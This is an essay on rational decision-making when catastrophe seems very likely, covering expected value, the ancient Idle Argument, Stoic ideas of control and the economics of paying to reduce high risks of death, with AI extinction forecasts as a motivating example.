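# Rational action when catastrophe is believed highly probable

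## What does a belief that catastrophe is very likely say about what to do?

Decision theory is the study of how a person should choose, given what she wants and how likely she thinks each outcome is. One of its practical questions is what people should do when they believe a disaster is very likely. Patients with advanced cancer face this question, as do commanders of garrisons too small to hold out, and so did people who expected a nuclear exchange during the Cold War. More recently, climate change and artificial intelligence (AI) have led people to ask it.

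Suppose two people agree that a disaster has a 95% chance of happening. One concludes that trying to prevent it is pointless, and the other concludes that preventing it matters more than anything else. Neither conclusion follows from the probability alone. The two also disagree, perhaps without noticing, about whether they can affect the outcome. He assumes that nothing he does would change it enough to be worth the trouble, and she assumes that something she does would.

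Real arguments for action usually include the extra premise that the action could help. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) sets out the view of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that works on the dangers of advanced AI. MIRI expects human extinction if researchers use anything like present methods to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at every kind of task, and it thinks this should prompt a rapid response from governments. It separately claims that a sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert the catastrophe. The case for urgency depends on that claim, because a reader who accepted the forecast but thought governments incapable of such a response would have no reason to lobby them.

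The case for giving up also needs more than a belief that catastrophe is very likely. A commenter on *EU Maximizing in a Gloomy World*, a short online post about this puzzle, cites the philosopher Karl Popper for the claim that people who think we are already doomed, and that effort is hopeless, do not try. Of those two beliefs, only the belief that effort is hopeless is a reason not to try.

### Who holds the belief

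Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. How to act when that risk is very high became a running debate among AI-risk researchers after April 2022, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, published a post titled "Death With Dignity".

Most AI researchers do not think such a catastrophe is very likely. AI Impacts surveyed researchers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The median estimate was 10% and the mean 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), and about a quarter gave 25% or more. Only one in ten of the researchers it contacted replied, so the figures are a rough guide even to researchers' opinions.

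Some estimates are much higher. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now directs the AI Futures Project, gives about a 70% chance that the present course ends in a catastrophe such as extinction, according to Sözcü's *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı*. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown, according to a note in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). In a September 2026 Public First poll of 2,064 American adults, 17% said AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026).

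Several of these figures come with conditions that matter for what to do. Kokotajlo's 70% is for the present course, and his group has published a plan for changing it. Williams's 70% assumes no regulation and no slowdown. A forecast of what happens without some measure is hardly evidence that the measure would be useless. Optimistic forecasts can be misread in the same way. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, a reader commenting on Hanania pointed out that some optimistic forecasters probably expect governments to ban or curb the technology, in which case their optimism is no argument against curbing it.

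A person deciding whether to act needs to know the baseline risk, which is the probability of the catastrophe before she takes the act into account, and the difference made, which is how much acting would change the outcome or its probability. Suppose she thinks the risk is 30% with a certain treaty and 80% without it, and that there is a 50% chance that governments will sign it. Her overall forecast is 55%. If a campaign would raise the chance of a signature from 50% to 52%, the risk falls to 54%. The campaign makes a difference of one percentage point, which she could not have worked out from the 55% forecast alone.

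What sort of number is a 55% or a 70% here? Nobody has worked it out from frequencies, since humanity has not gone extinct before. It is a degree of belief, a measure of how confident a person is on a scale from 0 to 1. The usual way to give this content is through betting: someone whose degree of belief in rain is 0.95 regards 95 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains. (Bets on extinction have the obvious problem that no winner could collect, but the idea carries over.)

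Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that such percentages sound scientific but have no data behind them. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field whose own estimate is 10% to 20%, calls them wild guesses. The objection seems right about precision, and it is a good reason to distrust anyone who makes much of the difference between 60% and 70%. But anyone deciding whether to act still has to rely on some degree of confidence that catastrophe will happen. The objection also applies at least as strongly to estimates of how much a given campaign or research project lowers the risk, since data on that are no easier to get.

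### Why unavoidable catastrophe drops out of the comparison

The expected value of an act is the sum of the values of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. A one-in-ten chance of saving 50 people is worth five lives in expectation. The mathematician Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, applies this reasoning to a new institute that wants to bring mathematicians into AI safety. If they could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1%, he writes, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million.

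That sum does not include the baseline risk. Multiplying a tenth of a percentage point by a world population of more than eight billion gives the same eight million expected lives saved whether extinction was 2% or 90% likely to begin with. This assumes the 0.1% is an absolute risk reduction, measured in percentage points, such as a fall from 20% to 19%. A relative risk reduction is measured as a fraction of the original risk, so a fall from 20% to 10% is a reduction of a half. If Gowers had meant a thousandth *of* the risk, and the risk were 30%, the expected saving would be about two and a half million lives.

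The baseline drops out because an expected-value comparison between two acts depends only on where their results differ. List the possible states of the world, described so that the choice itself does not alter how probable they are. Then, for acts *A* and *B*,

$$EV(A) - EV(B) = \sum_s p(s)\,[\,v(A,s) - v(B,s)\,]$$

where $p(s)$ is the probability of state $s$ and $v(A,s)$ is the value of what happens in that state if one does *A*. Wherever both acts lead to the same result, the bracket is zero, and multiplying zero by 0.94 does no more than multiplying it by 0.04.

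Suppose one act lowers the risk of a catastrophe from 95% to 94%, and another lowers it from 5% to 4%. In both cases, avoiding the catastrophe is worth 100 and suffering it is worth 0.

| State of the world | Probability, baseline 95% | Probability, baseline 5% | Value if one acts | Value if one does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe either way | 94% | 4% | 0 | 0 |
| The act prevents it | 1% | 1% | 100 | 0 |
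| No catastrophe either way | 5% | 95% | 100 | 100 |

With the high baseline, acting has an expected value of 6 and not acting 5. With the low one the figures are 96 and 95. The gain is 1 in both cases, and it comes entirely from the middle row. If the act costs the equivalent of 0.4 on the same scale, it is worth doing in both cases; if it costs 3, in neither. (This assumes that a one-point cut has the same value at both ends of the scale, which some people dispute.)

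*EU Maximizing in a Gloomy World* compares a fixed amount of doom to a sunk cost, money already spent that no later choice can recover. *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom*, a personal essay by a parent who thinks AI will probably kill everyone, makes the same point by asking whether you would burn your last thousand dollars if a fire had destroyed the other $999,000 of your million in cash.

However, the cancelling covers only those states in which the acts lead to the same result in every respect that matters. Suppose a patient has a 95% chance of dying this year, and a treatment would lower it to 94% but take three months in hospital. In the 94% of cases where she dies either way, the death cancels, but the three months do not, because she could have spent them at home. A high baseline risk can therefore justifiably change what a person is willing to give up for an attempt to reduce it.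 It also bears on choices unrelated to preventing the disaster, such as how much to save for old age. *A Slow Guide* grants that in theory doom shifts the balance toward enjoying what one can now, though its author doubts that the shift is large in practice, since people need a certain amount of present enjoyment to function.

Second, the one-point reduction is a net figure. An act that prevents the catastrophe in 4% of cases and causes it in another 3% also lowers the risk from 95% to 94%, so anyone considering a drastic measure has to estimate both numbers.

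Third, a high probability of catastrophe can be evidence about how much an action would reduce the risk. Suppose three independent dangers each have a 60% chance of causing the disaster. Together they make it 93.6% likely, and removing one lowers that to 84%, a cut of 9.6 points. If that danger were the only one, removing it would cut the risk by 60 points. Someone who is pessimistic because he sees many separate routes to disaster therefore has reason to expect less from closing any one of them. But his reason for doing less is the smaller cut, and someone who reached 93.6% because of a single danger would not have that reason.

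A high baseline risk also leaves more room for improvement. A tenfold cut removes 15.3 percentage points from a 17% chance of extinction and 1.8 from a 2% chance, so if both cuts took the same resources, the first would be worth over eight times as much. Another of Hanania's readers argued that the two risks call for much the same policy, namely trying to reduce them by a few orders of magnitude, which is plausible as a description of the aim but leaves out this difference in benefit. A high risk by itself raises the limit on how much good anyone could do, but it doesn't determine how close a particular person can get to that limit.

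### The same cut on other scales

People who disagree about whether a one-point cut in risk is impressive are often using different scales. Besides absolute and relative reductions, they can use the odds of success, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. When the risk is 95%, the odds of success are 5 to 95, or about 0.053. The log odds are the logarithm of that ratio, about −2.94 using the natural logarithm. They are zero at an even chance and negative when failure is more likely than success.

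| Risk before and after | Absolute cut | Relative cut | Odds of success | Rise in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% to 94% | 1 point | about 1% | 0.053 to 0.064 | 0.19 |
| 50% to 49% | 1 point | 2% | 1.00 to 1.04 | 0.04 |
| 5% to 4% | 1 point | 20% | 19 to 24 | 0.23 |

Cutting the risk from 95% to 94% looks small as a relative reduction, about a hundredth, but it raises the chance of success by a fifth, from 5% to 6%. In log odds, the cuts at the two ends are nearly equal, and each is about five times as large as a one-point cut from an even chance. The choice of scale doesn't change the expected values in the earlier example, but log odds are useful for estimating how much work it takes to cut the risk by a point.

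### Believing, doing and feeling

What to believe about a catastrophe, what to do about it and what to feel about it are separate questions, but people often treat an answer to one as an answer to another. (*A Slow Guide* adds a fourth question, what to pay attention to.) Evidence should settle what to believe. What to do depends on how much difference each action would make and on its downsides. What to feel is harder to determine, and knowing the probability of catastrophe or having a plan doesn't settle it.

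Gowers admits that he let the second question interfere with the first. Part of him resisted thinking about extinction from AI because he feared the duty that might come with believing in it. He wondered whether, if he came to believe there was a 30% chance of it within five years, he could look his one-year-old grandson in the face without making a big effort to reduce that chance. A person can also talk himself into despair because it would excuse him from acting.

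Feelings distort belief too. *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* notes that a depressed person's predictions all tend to become gloomier, and that deciding doom is certain can be easier to bear than staying unsure. Its author puts the chance of things going well at perhaps 3% or 5% and refuses to raise that estimate for comfort, but keeps trying because a small probability of an enormously good future still has a large expected value. This position is at least consistent, because how likely success is and whether it is worth trying for are separate questions.

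The two posts give different advice about feelings. *EU Maximizing in a Gloomy World* treats gloom as a tool, useful when it concerns something a person can affect and useless when it concerns something out of her control, so after a bad update she should let herself feel the pain and then go back to maximizing expected value. *A Slow Guide* asks people to make room for grief whether or not it is useful, and to carry on alongside it. The second advice seems easier to follow, since few people can stop grieving on learning that it does no good. The first also depends heavily on separating what a person can control from what she can't, and a risk that someone can lower from 95% to 94%, but no further, does not fit neatly into either category.

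## How does lacking control over an outcome differ from being unable to affect it?

A person can affect many outcomes that are out of her control, though *EU Maximizing in a Gloomy World* treats what she can affect and what is out of her control as opposites. Parents, for example, affect whether their child grows up happy, but they don't control it. This is easy to miss when a catastrophe looks very likely, because "I can't stop it" is then true of almost everyone, and it sounds a lot like "nothing I do matters".

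Control and influence can be defined using two probabilities. Let $p_1$ be the probability of success if a person acts, and $p_0$ the probability if she does not. She has control over the outcome when $p_1$ is close to 1 and $p_0$ is close to 0, because her choice then effectively determines the outcome. She has no influence when $p_1$ and $p_0$ are equal. If they differ, she has some influence, and $p_1 - p_0$ is the difference that acting makes to the probability of success. The figures below are invented, but the order of the examples should be uncontroversial.

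| Act and hoped-for result | Success if one acts | Success if one does not | Difference made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipping a switch to light a room | 99.9% | 0.1% | 99.8 points |
| Taking a course of treatment to survive an illness | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| Voting so that one's candidate wins a close election | 50.0005% | 49.9995% | 0.001 points |
| Shouting at a distant star so that it does not become a supernova | 70% | 70% | none |

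Even a light switch gives slightly less than complete control. The online book *Meaningness* points out that a meteor could hit any device at any moment and stop it from doing what its owner wants. So nobody ever has complete control, and "it's outside my control" is, strictly speaking, true of everything. If that were a good reason to give up on preventing a catastrophe, it would also be a good reason not to bother using a light switch.

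A person can lack full control over an outcome in different ways. If a wound has a 90% chance of healing untreated and a 99% chance with antibiotics, treating it makes healing nearly certain, but healing was already likely. If a patient will certainly die without an operation and has a 5% chance of surviving with it, the surgeon will probably fail, but the patient's only chance depends on him. A person can also have no influence over an outcome and still have a good chance of getting the one she wants.

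Both probabilities concern what an act would cause, not what it indicates. Rain is more likely on days when people carry umbrellas, but leaving an umbrella at home doesn't prevent rain.

### The Idle Argument

The Idle Argument is an ancient argument that effort is always pointless. The Roman statesman Cicero illustrates it in *De Fato* (translated 1942) with the example of a sick person. You are fated either to recover or not to, and whichever is fated will happen whether or not you call a doctor, so there is no point in calling one. Philosophers gave the argument its name because anyone who followed it would never do anything. The Stoics held that everything happens by fate, and critics used the argument to claim that this belief leads to fatalism, the view that an outcome will happen, or not, whatever anyone does.

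Someone who gives up the belief in fate still faces the argument because, as Cicero observes, it works just as well without the word "fate". If it has been true from all eternity that you will recover, then you will recover whether or not you call a doctor, and the rest follows as before.

The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus replied that many events are fated only together with other events. If Laius is fated to have a son, Oedipus, it would be absurd to add "whether or not Laius sleeps with a woman". Likewise, if Milo will wrestle at Olympia, it doesn't follow that he will wrestle whether or not he has an opponent. In the same way, if a patient is going to recover because a doctor treats her, then her calling the doctor is as fated as her recovery, and it is false that she will recover whether or not she calls one.

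Another of Chrysippus' examples resembles a modern forecast even more closely. Ferreira (2012), in *Is Diogenianus … a Source for Chrysippus' Reply to the Idle Argument?*, translates a passage in which someone predicts that the boxer Hegesarchus will leave a match without a scratch. It would be silly for Hegesarchus to fight with his hands down because of this prediction, since it was based on how well he keeps his guard. Predictions of failure can also depend on expected conduct. If a trainer predicts that a boxer will lose because he never keeps his guard up, the boxer has learned something about what to do.

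The scholar Keith Seddon, quoted in Classical Wisdom's *Fate and Free Will*, objects to the reply. He argues that if prior causes made you call the doctor, it is hard to see in what sense you exercised free will. This may well be a problem for the Stoics, but the Idle Argument was about whether calling the doctor helps, not whether the patient calls freely.

Chrysippus allowed that some events are fated on their own, and his example, that Socrates will die on a particular day, has puzzled scholars. As Ferreira reports, David Sedley takes it to mean that Socrates would have died that day whatever he did. If he had escaped from prison, the authorities would have recaptured him, or he would have fallen ill while fleeing. Susanne Bobzien objects that this reading restores the argument for idleness, because if some deaths are fixed in this way and nobody can tell which, a patient could suppose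 that his own is one of them and not call a doctor.

Sedley's reading fairly describes having no influence over an outcome, and some people do think about catastrophe this way. They believe that if one laboratory is stopped, another will do the same thing a year later. The claim is coherent, but it needs evidence about each route to catastrophe, which a high overall probability doesn't provide. Bobzien's worry also looks less serious once the patient thinks in probabilities. Suppose he thinks there is a 90% chance that he will die whatever he does, and a 10% chance that treatment would improve his odds of survival by 20 percentage points. Then treatment improves them by 2 points overall. The possibility that he is doomed reduces the expected benefit of treatment without eliminating it, though if the treatment is unpleasant enough, the smaller benefit might be a reason to refuse it.

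### Which step fails

The philosopher Michael Dummett remembered a version of the argument that was popular in London during the bombing of the Second World War, when people spoke of a bomb that "had my number on it". In his *Bringing About the Past* (1964), he sets off for the shelter when the siren sounds, and a fatalist tells him that either a bomb is going to kill him or it isn't. If it is, his precautions won't work, and if it isn't, he doesn't need them.

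The half about superfluous precautions goes like this:

1. You will survive the raid.
2. So, if you take no precautions, you will survive.
3. So any precautions you take make no difference to your survival.

Dummett grants the move from 1 to 2. In a weak sense of "if", "if A, then B" is true whenever B is true, whether or not A and B are connected. In that same sense, it is also true whenever A is false. Suppose you go to the shelter. Then "if you take no precautions, you will survive" and "if you take no precautions, you will die" are both true, because you are taking precautions. The sentence about dying, together with "if you take precautions, you will survive", is all Dummett requires for saying that the shelter can be effective. So line 2 doesn't rule out that the shelter saves you, and line 3 does not follow.

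More informally, the fatalist needs the claim that you would have survived even if you had stayed in bed. He has only the claim that you will survive, and that may be true because you are going to the shelter. (Dummett avoids putting it this way because he thinks this stronger sense of "if" is notoriously hard to explain.) The half of the argument about people who die has a similar gap. If a bomb kills you, any precautions you took failed, but it doesn't follow that the ones you neglected would have failed too.

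Berkovski, in *Logical fatalism and causal nihilism*, thinks this logical fatalism would commit its defenders to denying causation altogether, which he treats as a refutation. That seems right for the air raid. Anyone who concludes that shelters never save people, merely because each person either will or won't survive, is denying that walls have effects.

Even if the Idle Argument worked, it would show only that we lack control over an outcome, not that we can't influence it. Ferreira formalizes the argument and finds that "it is idle to call a doctor" can only mean that it is not the case both that calling ensures recovery and that not calling prevents it. Calling could still influence recovery, because many useful precautions are neither sufficient nor necessary. Seat belts are useful, for example, even though some people die wearing them and others survive without them.

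Dummett makes a related point with a tribal chief who dances in the belief that this makes the young men brave on a lion hunt. Dummett thinks it would be unreasonable to demand that the chief treat the dance either as a guarantee of bravery or as wholly unconnected with it. If he has grounds to believe in a significant positive correlation, he has a motive to dance, even though the dance sometimes fails. (As the umbrellas show, a correlation is only a motive if it isn't explained by something else, but the point about guarantees stands.)

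### What a forecast implies about influence

A 95% probability of catastrophe does not imply that the catastrophe is very likely whatever one does. The 95% is an average over the things the forecaster might do, weighted by how likely she is to do them, so the probability could be much lower for some of those actions. Hardly anyone who expects a catastrophe today argues from fate, but inferring "whatever I do" from a high probability is more common and has the same gap as the air-raid argument.

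It does establish something, though. Let $P$ be a person's probability of catastrophe, and let $q$ be the probability she gives to her performing some act. Success happens either with the act or without it, so

$$1 - P = q\,p_1 + (1 - q)\,p_0 .$$

The last term cannot be less than zero, and therefore

$$p_1 \le \frac{1 - P}{q} .$$

This bound is simple arithmetic, not a finding from the literature. If 50 of 1,000 equally likely futures turn out well and she acts in all 1,000, she succeeds in 5% of them. If she acts in only 100, those 100 might include all 50 good futures, and her chance of success if she acts would then be 50%.

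| Probability that she acts, when catastrophe is 95% likely | Highest possible chance of success if she acts |
|---|---|
| 100% | 5% |
| 90% | about 5.6% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 5% | 100% |

A pessimistic forecast limits what a person can hope for from things she is certain to do. Someone who is certain to spend this year on safety research, and who thinks catastrophe is 95% likely, can't also believe that her research gives the world an even chance of avoiding it. But she could consistently believe that an act she doesn't expect to take would make catastrophe much less likely.

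The bound is a ceiling, not an estimate, so acting may help less than the bound allows. Suppose again that catastrophe is 95% likely and that she gives herself a 10% chance of acting. Acting could raise the chance of success from zero to 50%, raise it from 3% to 23%, or leave it at 5%. Each case averages out to a 5% chance of success, so she can't learn from the forecast which is right and has to look at what the act would do.

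The same arithmetic explains how someone can forecast disaster and campaign for a treaty without contradicting herself. If she thinks extinction is 95% likely, she can also think that a certain treaty would have a 90% chance of preventing it, as long as she puts the chance of governments signing the treaty at about 5.6% or less. Her pessimism is then mostly about governments. Critics who say that nobody so pessimistic could believe in the treaty overlook this. However, a supporter who expects governments to sign can't consistently keep the 95% estimate.

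A person's decision to act can be a sign of how things already stand. If a patient will agree to surgery only when a scan shows a small tumour, she will survive in many of the futures where she has surgery, partly because her tumour is small in those futures. She would do better to wait for the scan and then compare her chances of survival with and without surgery.

If a person is certain of catastrophe, the ceiling is zero for any act she thinks she might perform. Dummett reaches the same conclusion without numbers, arguing that if I think I can predict that an event won't occur, I cannot consistently believe that I can bring it about. But he distinguishes this kind of prediction, which is based on causal laws, from knowledge of the future based on my intentions. For example, I may be sure that I won't phone my brother tonight because I have decided not to, but that is no evidence that I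 couldn't.

### Uncertainty about one's own choices

The number $q$ in the formula is unusual because it is the probability that a person gives to her own choice. Hansson (2017), in *Uncertainty and Control*, distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty is a lack of knowledge, while agentive uncertainty is about something the person hasn't decided yet, or hasn't decided firmly enough. A teacher and her student may both be uncertain what grade he will get, the student because he doesn't know it and the teacher because she hasn't decided it.

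The person in the earlier example could raise the chance of success from 3% to 23% by acting. When she gave herself a 10% chance of acting, she put the chance of catastrophe at 95%. If she now firmly decides to act, her forecast should fall to 77%. She could easily make the mistake of treating the 95% as a fixed fact about the world while deliberating. If she kept that forecast after deciding to act, she would have to lower the chance of success given the act from 23% to 5%, as if her determination had made the act less effective.

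One person may have to predict an outcome that another can decide. Most citizens can only estimate whether a government will sign a treaty. A minister who says that the treaty is unlikely, when the main doubt is whether he will support it himself, is treating his own decision as something to predict.

Hansson describes a smaller-scale case of this confusion. Pat wants to be faithful to her partner and knows that alcohol weakens her resolve. Alone in a bar with a man who keeps offering her drinks, she tells herself that what happens, happens, and that it is meaningless even to try. Hansson thinks it would be more sensible for her to treat the matter as hers to decide. In another of his cases, a secret agent resolves never to talk under torture, and on that basis volunteers for a dangerous mission although she knows far more secrets than the other candidates. Here it seems wiser for her to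 treat her behaviour as something to predict, as she would a colleague's, rather than as something she can simply decide.

An intermediate case is someone who has resolved to go to the gym twice a week and is deciding whether to buy a year's membership. The membership is cheaper if she keeps to her plan. Most beginners don't, so paying per visit would probably be cheaper for her, but buying the membership may help her keep to the plan. Hansson thinks she can reasonably either assume that she will keep to it or predict whether she will, and that no general rule determines when to use each approach.

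Hansson's own suggestion is pragmatic. A doctor tells a smoker that she can quit if she makes a real effort, because hearing this improves her chances. If she fails, a good doctor asks what could change in her circumstances before the next attempt, rather than telling her that the failure was entirely within her control. Ideally, people would advise themselves the same way, but Hansson admits that this is difficult, since we can't usually believe something just because believing it would help.

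For work against a likely catastrophe, I'd-probably-give-up-anyway reasoning is legitimate about a ten-year commitment, where the record of other people who made similar commitments is good evidence. It is much less legitimate about this afternoon. Hansson wonders whether an illusion of control, the common tendency to overestimate one's chances of succeeding, might be a useful form of irrationality. *Meaningness* gives a reason for caution: people who think that they have more control than they do take larger risks than they should, and a setback can flip them into the opposite illusion, that they have no control at all. (Psychologists have studied something like this as learned helplessness.)

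### The Stoic division and the archer

The Stoics also gave the best-known advice about things outside our control. The *Handbook* of Epictetus, a later Stoic, opens by dividing everything into what is within our power, such as opinions, motivations and desires, and what isn't, such as the body, property and reputation. A person who cares only about what is within her power will avoid much misery.

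The Greek phrase behind the Stoic dichotomy of control means roughly "up to us". Tremblay, in *What Many People Misunderstand about the Stoic Dichotomy of Control*, takes it to cover whatever nothing external can stop, and argues that it is a mistake to read the dichotomy as a division between what we control and what we don't. A bad temper is up to its owner, even though he can't just decide to be calm, because only his own character prevents him from being calm. Playing well in a football match isn't up to the player, although he strongly influences it, because flu or a sprained ankle could prevent it. On this reading, neither averting a catastrophe nor switching on a light is up to anyone.

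The physician Ronald Pies, commenting on Tremblay's essay, objects that dependence comes in degrees. How much pain a patient feels after surgery depends partly on her and partly on the disease and the drugs. Tremblay replies that the physical sensation is not up to her, but her judgement that it is bad is. This reply keeps the division between what is and isn't up to us by separating the sensation from the judgement, but an outcome such as survival contains no judgement to separate. William Irvine, a modern writer on Stoicism, accepts a middle category. Abdaal, in *The Trichotomy of Control*, quotes him as saying that a Stoic will be careful about which goals to adopt for things over which one has "some but not complete control", such as winning a tennis match.

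In Cicero's *De Finibus* (translated 1931), the speaker defending the Stoics describes a man aiming a spear or an arrow at a mark. The man's ultimate end is to do everything he can to aim straight, while hitting the mark is "to be chosen" but not "to be desired". He tries in earnest to hit it, but whether he has done well doesn't depend on things he can't control, such as the wind. The speaker later adds that we should judge virtuous actions to be right from when they begin, whether or not they succeed.

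This has considerable merit as advice about feelings, particularly when the odds are bad. If a person's best available action lowers the risk from 95% to 94%, the catastrophe will very probably happen anyway. If she judged herself by the result, she would almost certainly blame herself, however well she chose.

Advice to care about trying hard and not about the outcome doesn't help someone decide where to direct her effort. Suppose she has one free evening a week and can spend it on a campaign that would lower the risk of catastrophe by one in a million or on another that would lower it by one in a hundred million. Both outcomes are outside her control, and she can try equally hard in either campaign. The campaigns differ only in that one would reduce the risk a hundred times as much, and that is a difference in outcome, which she has supposedly learned not to care about.

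The Stoics recognized that some outcomes are preferable to others. Cicero's speaker says that health is preferable to sickness, and that wisdom would have no task if everything apart from virtue were absolutely indifferent. But he compares wisdom to dancing, where the aim is the performance itself, and contrasts it with medicine and navigation, whose ends lie outside the art. The comparison with dancing is a poor fit for preventing a catastrophe, which is much more like medicine. A doctor can keep her peace of mind when a patient dies after she did everything well, but she still has to choose between treatments by how many patients survive them.

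## Is it worth less to reduce a high risk than a low one?

In an expected-value calculation, cutting a risk from 95% to 94% is worth as much as cutting it from 5% to 4%, if survival is equally valuable in both cases. Many people feel that a cut is worth more when it brings them close to safety. But economists have found cases in which a cut is worth more when the risk is high, because someone who will probably die has less use for money. Some philosophers argue that the more danger humanity is in, the less there is to gain from reducing that danger.

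### Paying to remove a bullet

In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky discussed a Russian roulette problem that they credited to the economist Richard Zeckhauser. You have to play one round with a six-chambered revolver, but you can first pay to remove a bullet. Would you pay more if the gun held four bullets or if it held only one? Removing a bullet lowers the risk of death by about 17 percentage points either way. Most people say they would pay more to remove the only bullet. Psychologists call this tendency to put more value on a change in probability when it makes an outcome certain or impossible the certainty effect.

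Zeckhauser thinks a rational person would pay more to remove one of four bullets than to remove the only bullet, as long as money is useless to him once he is dead. After removing one of four, he still has an even chance of dying, in which case he won't miss the money, whereas after removing the only bullet he is certain to survive and be poorer.

To put numbers on this, suppose he has 100,000 dollars, values wealth $w$ at $\sqrt{w}$ if he lives, and counts death as zero. (The square root means that each extra dollar matters less the richer he is.) With four bullets in the gun, his chance of survival is one in three, and removing one raises it to one in two. The most he should pay is the amount $m$ that makes paying exactly as good as declining:

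$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{100{,}000 - m} = \tfrac{1}{3}\sqrt{100{,}000}$$

This gives about 55,600 dollars. Removing the only bullet raises his chance of survival from 5/6 to 1, and the same calculation gives about 30,600 dollars.

| Change in the chance of survival | Points gained | Most he should pay |
|---|---|---|
| 1% to 2% | 1 | 75,000 |
| 1/3 to 1/2 (one bullet of four) | 16.7 | 55,600 |
| 2/3 to 1 (both of two bullets) | 33.3 | 55,600 |
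| 5/6 to 1 (the only bullet) | 16.7 | 30,600 |
| 98% to 99% | 1 | 2,000 |

On these assumptions, the amount he should pay depends only on the proportion by which his chance of survival rises. He should pay about 37 times as much to raise that chance from 1% to 2% as to raise it from 98% to 99%. If all six chambers are full, he should give everything he has to remove one bullet, and he can't offer more than that to remove all six.

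In the table, removing one bullet of four is worth the same as removing both of two, and this holds for any way of valuing money, not just the square root. The economist Steven Landsburg, who admits he got the answer wrong himself, gives the argument in The Big Questions' *Another Rationality Test*. Emptying a six-chambered gun that holds two bullets removes a one-in-three risk of death, and so does emptying a three-chambered gun that holds one, so you should pay the same for either. Your captors then add a coin toss. On heads they shoot you at once, and on tails you play with the three-chambered gun. Your price for emptying it should not change, because on heads neither the bullet nor the money matters to you. Together, the coin toss and the three-chambered gun give you the same chances as a six-chambered gun with four bullets, of which you can pay to remove only one.

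Adding the coin toss is the contentious step. It relies on the independence axiom of standard decision theory, which implies that your choice between two options should not depend on the chance of a third outcome that would happen whichever you chose.

The argument also depends heavily on money being useless to the dead. In *Zeckhauser's roulette*, a forum discussion of the problem, one commenter assumes instead that losing the money is just as bad for someone who dies, perhaps because he wants to leave it to his children. If each dollar also matters equally, what he should pay depends only on how many percentage points of risk he removes. Removing two bullets is then worth twice as much as removing one, and removing one of four is worth the same as removing the only one. The person who opened the discussion defends the popular preference differently, arguing that if he died with two bullets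 in the gun, both of which he could have removed, he would be a cheapskate who got himself killed, whereas with four he would be a victim. That may be a fair account of how people would talk about him afterwards, but it is little evidence of what his life is worth to him.

### The dead-anyway effect

Pratt and Zeckhauser (1996), in *Willingness to Pay and the Distribution of Risk and Wealth*, give the general theory. Let $L(w)$ be the value of having wealth $w$ if one lives and $D(w)$ its value if one dies. A person with a risk of death $p$ can buy a cut of $d$. The most he will pay, $m$, satisfies

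$$(p-d)\,D(w-m) + (1-p+d)\,L(w-m) = p\,D(w) + (1-p)\,L(w).$$

In Pratt and Zeckhauser's example, a person has wealth of 50, $D(w) = \ln w$ and $L(w) = 10 + 5\ln w$, so an extra dollar matters a fifth as much to him if he dies as if he lives. He will pay 15.7, nearly a third of his wealth, to cut his risk of death from 0.25 to 0.1875. If his risk were 0.75, he would pay about 25.5 for the same cut of 6.25 points. The more likely he is to die, the less utility he expects to lose by spending, which Pratt and Zeckhauser call the dead-anyway effect.

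Pratt and Zeckhauser describe an opposing effect, the high-payment effect, which appears when a few people bear a risk that many could have shared. A person who spends a large part of his wealth on safety grows poorer, so each further dollar is harder to give up. They write that a community near a toxic waste dump might pay a million dollars to eliminate a tenth of an expected death, but a typical individual who faced the whole one-in-ten risk alone would hardly pay that much. In their example, concentrating a risk on fewer people raises the total they would pay to cut it by a tenth but lowers the total they would pay to cut it by a quarter, because the larger cut costs enough to impoverish them.

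Pratt and Zeckhauser argue that governments should not spend lavishly on people who are close to death just because those people would do so themselves. A dying patient spends freely because money has lost most of its value to him, but a government spends money raised from everyone, and most of those people will survive and still have a use for it. Pratt and Zeckhauser ask what people would agree to before they knew how much danger they would be in. If everyone had the same wealth, they would agree to spend each dollar wherever it removed the most risk, so a one-percentage-point cut in risk would count the same for a person in great danger as for a person who was nearly safe.

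This argument doesn't fit human extinction well, because the taxpayers and the potential victims are the same people. Everyone's savings may turn out to be worthless, so there is no healthy majority whose money keeps its value. The dead-anyway effect could therefore apply to a whole society, but only to resources, such as pension funds, that people would otherwise use after the danger had passed, and not to money or time they would otherwise enjoy this year.

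The effect also depends on Pratt and Zeckhauser's assumption that there is no insurance, as Breyer and Felder (2002) point out in *The Dead-Anyway Effect Revis(it)ed*. Suppose instead that people can exchange their savings for a larger sum paid only if they survive, funded by the savings of those who die. At fair odds, someone with a 50% chance of survival doubles her money if she lives. A higher risk of death makes her richer if she survives, so if she is risk-averse about money, she will still pay more for safety, but because of this extra wealth rather than because she might be dead anyway.

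Breyer and Felder find that the effect can reverse when people care about their heirs. For example, a father's family may depend on his wages, which will stop when he dies, and he may be unable to buy life insurance. His savings may then matter more if he dies than if he lives, in which case a higher risk of death is a reason to keep them. The empirical evidence is mixed. Breyer and Felder cite a 1987 questionnaire study by Smith and Desvousges, in which people bid more for safety when the baseline risk was smaller in most comparisons. They also cite a 2001 study that found no significant effect of age or recent hospital stays on how much people valued money.

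### Giving extra weight to near-certainty

Everything so far assumes that a rational person maximizes expected utility. The philosopher Lara Buchak argues in *Risk and Rationality* (2013) that rational people may also differ in how much weight they give to unlikely good results. In her theory, risk-weighted expected utility, a person starts with the utility of the worst possible result and adds each successive improvement in utility, multiplied by a function of the probability of doing at least that well. Expected utility is the special case in which the function leaves the probability unchanged.

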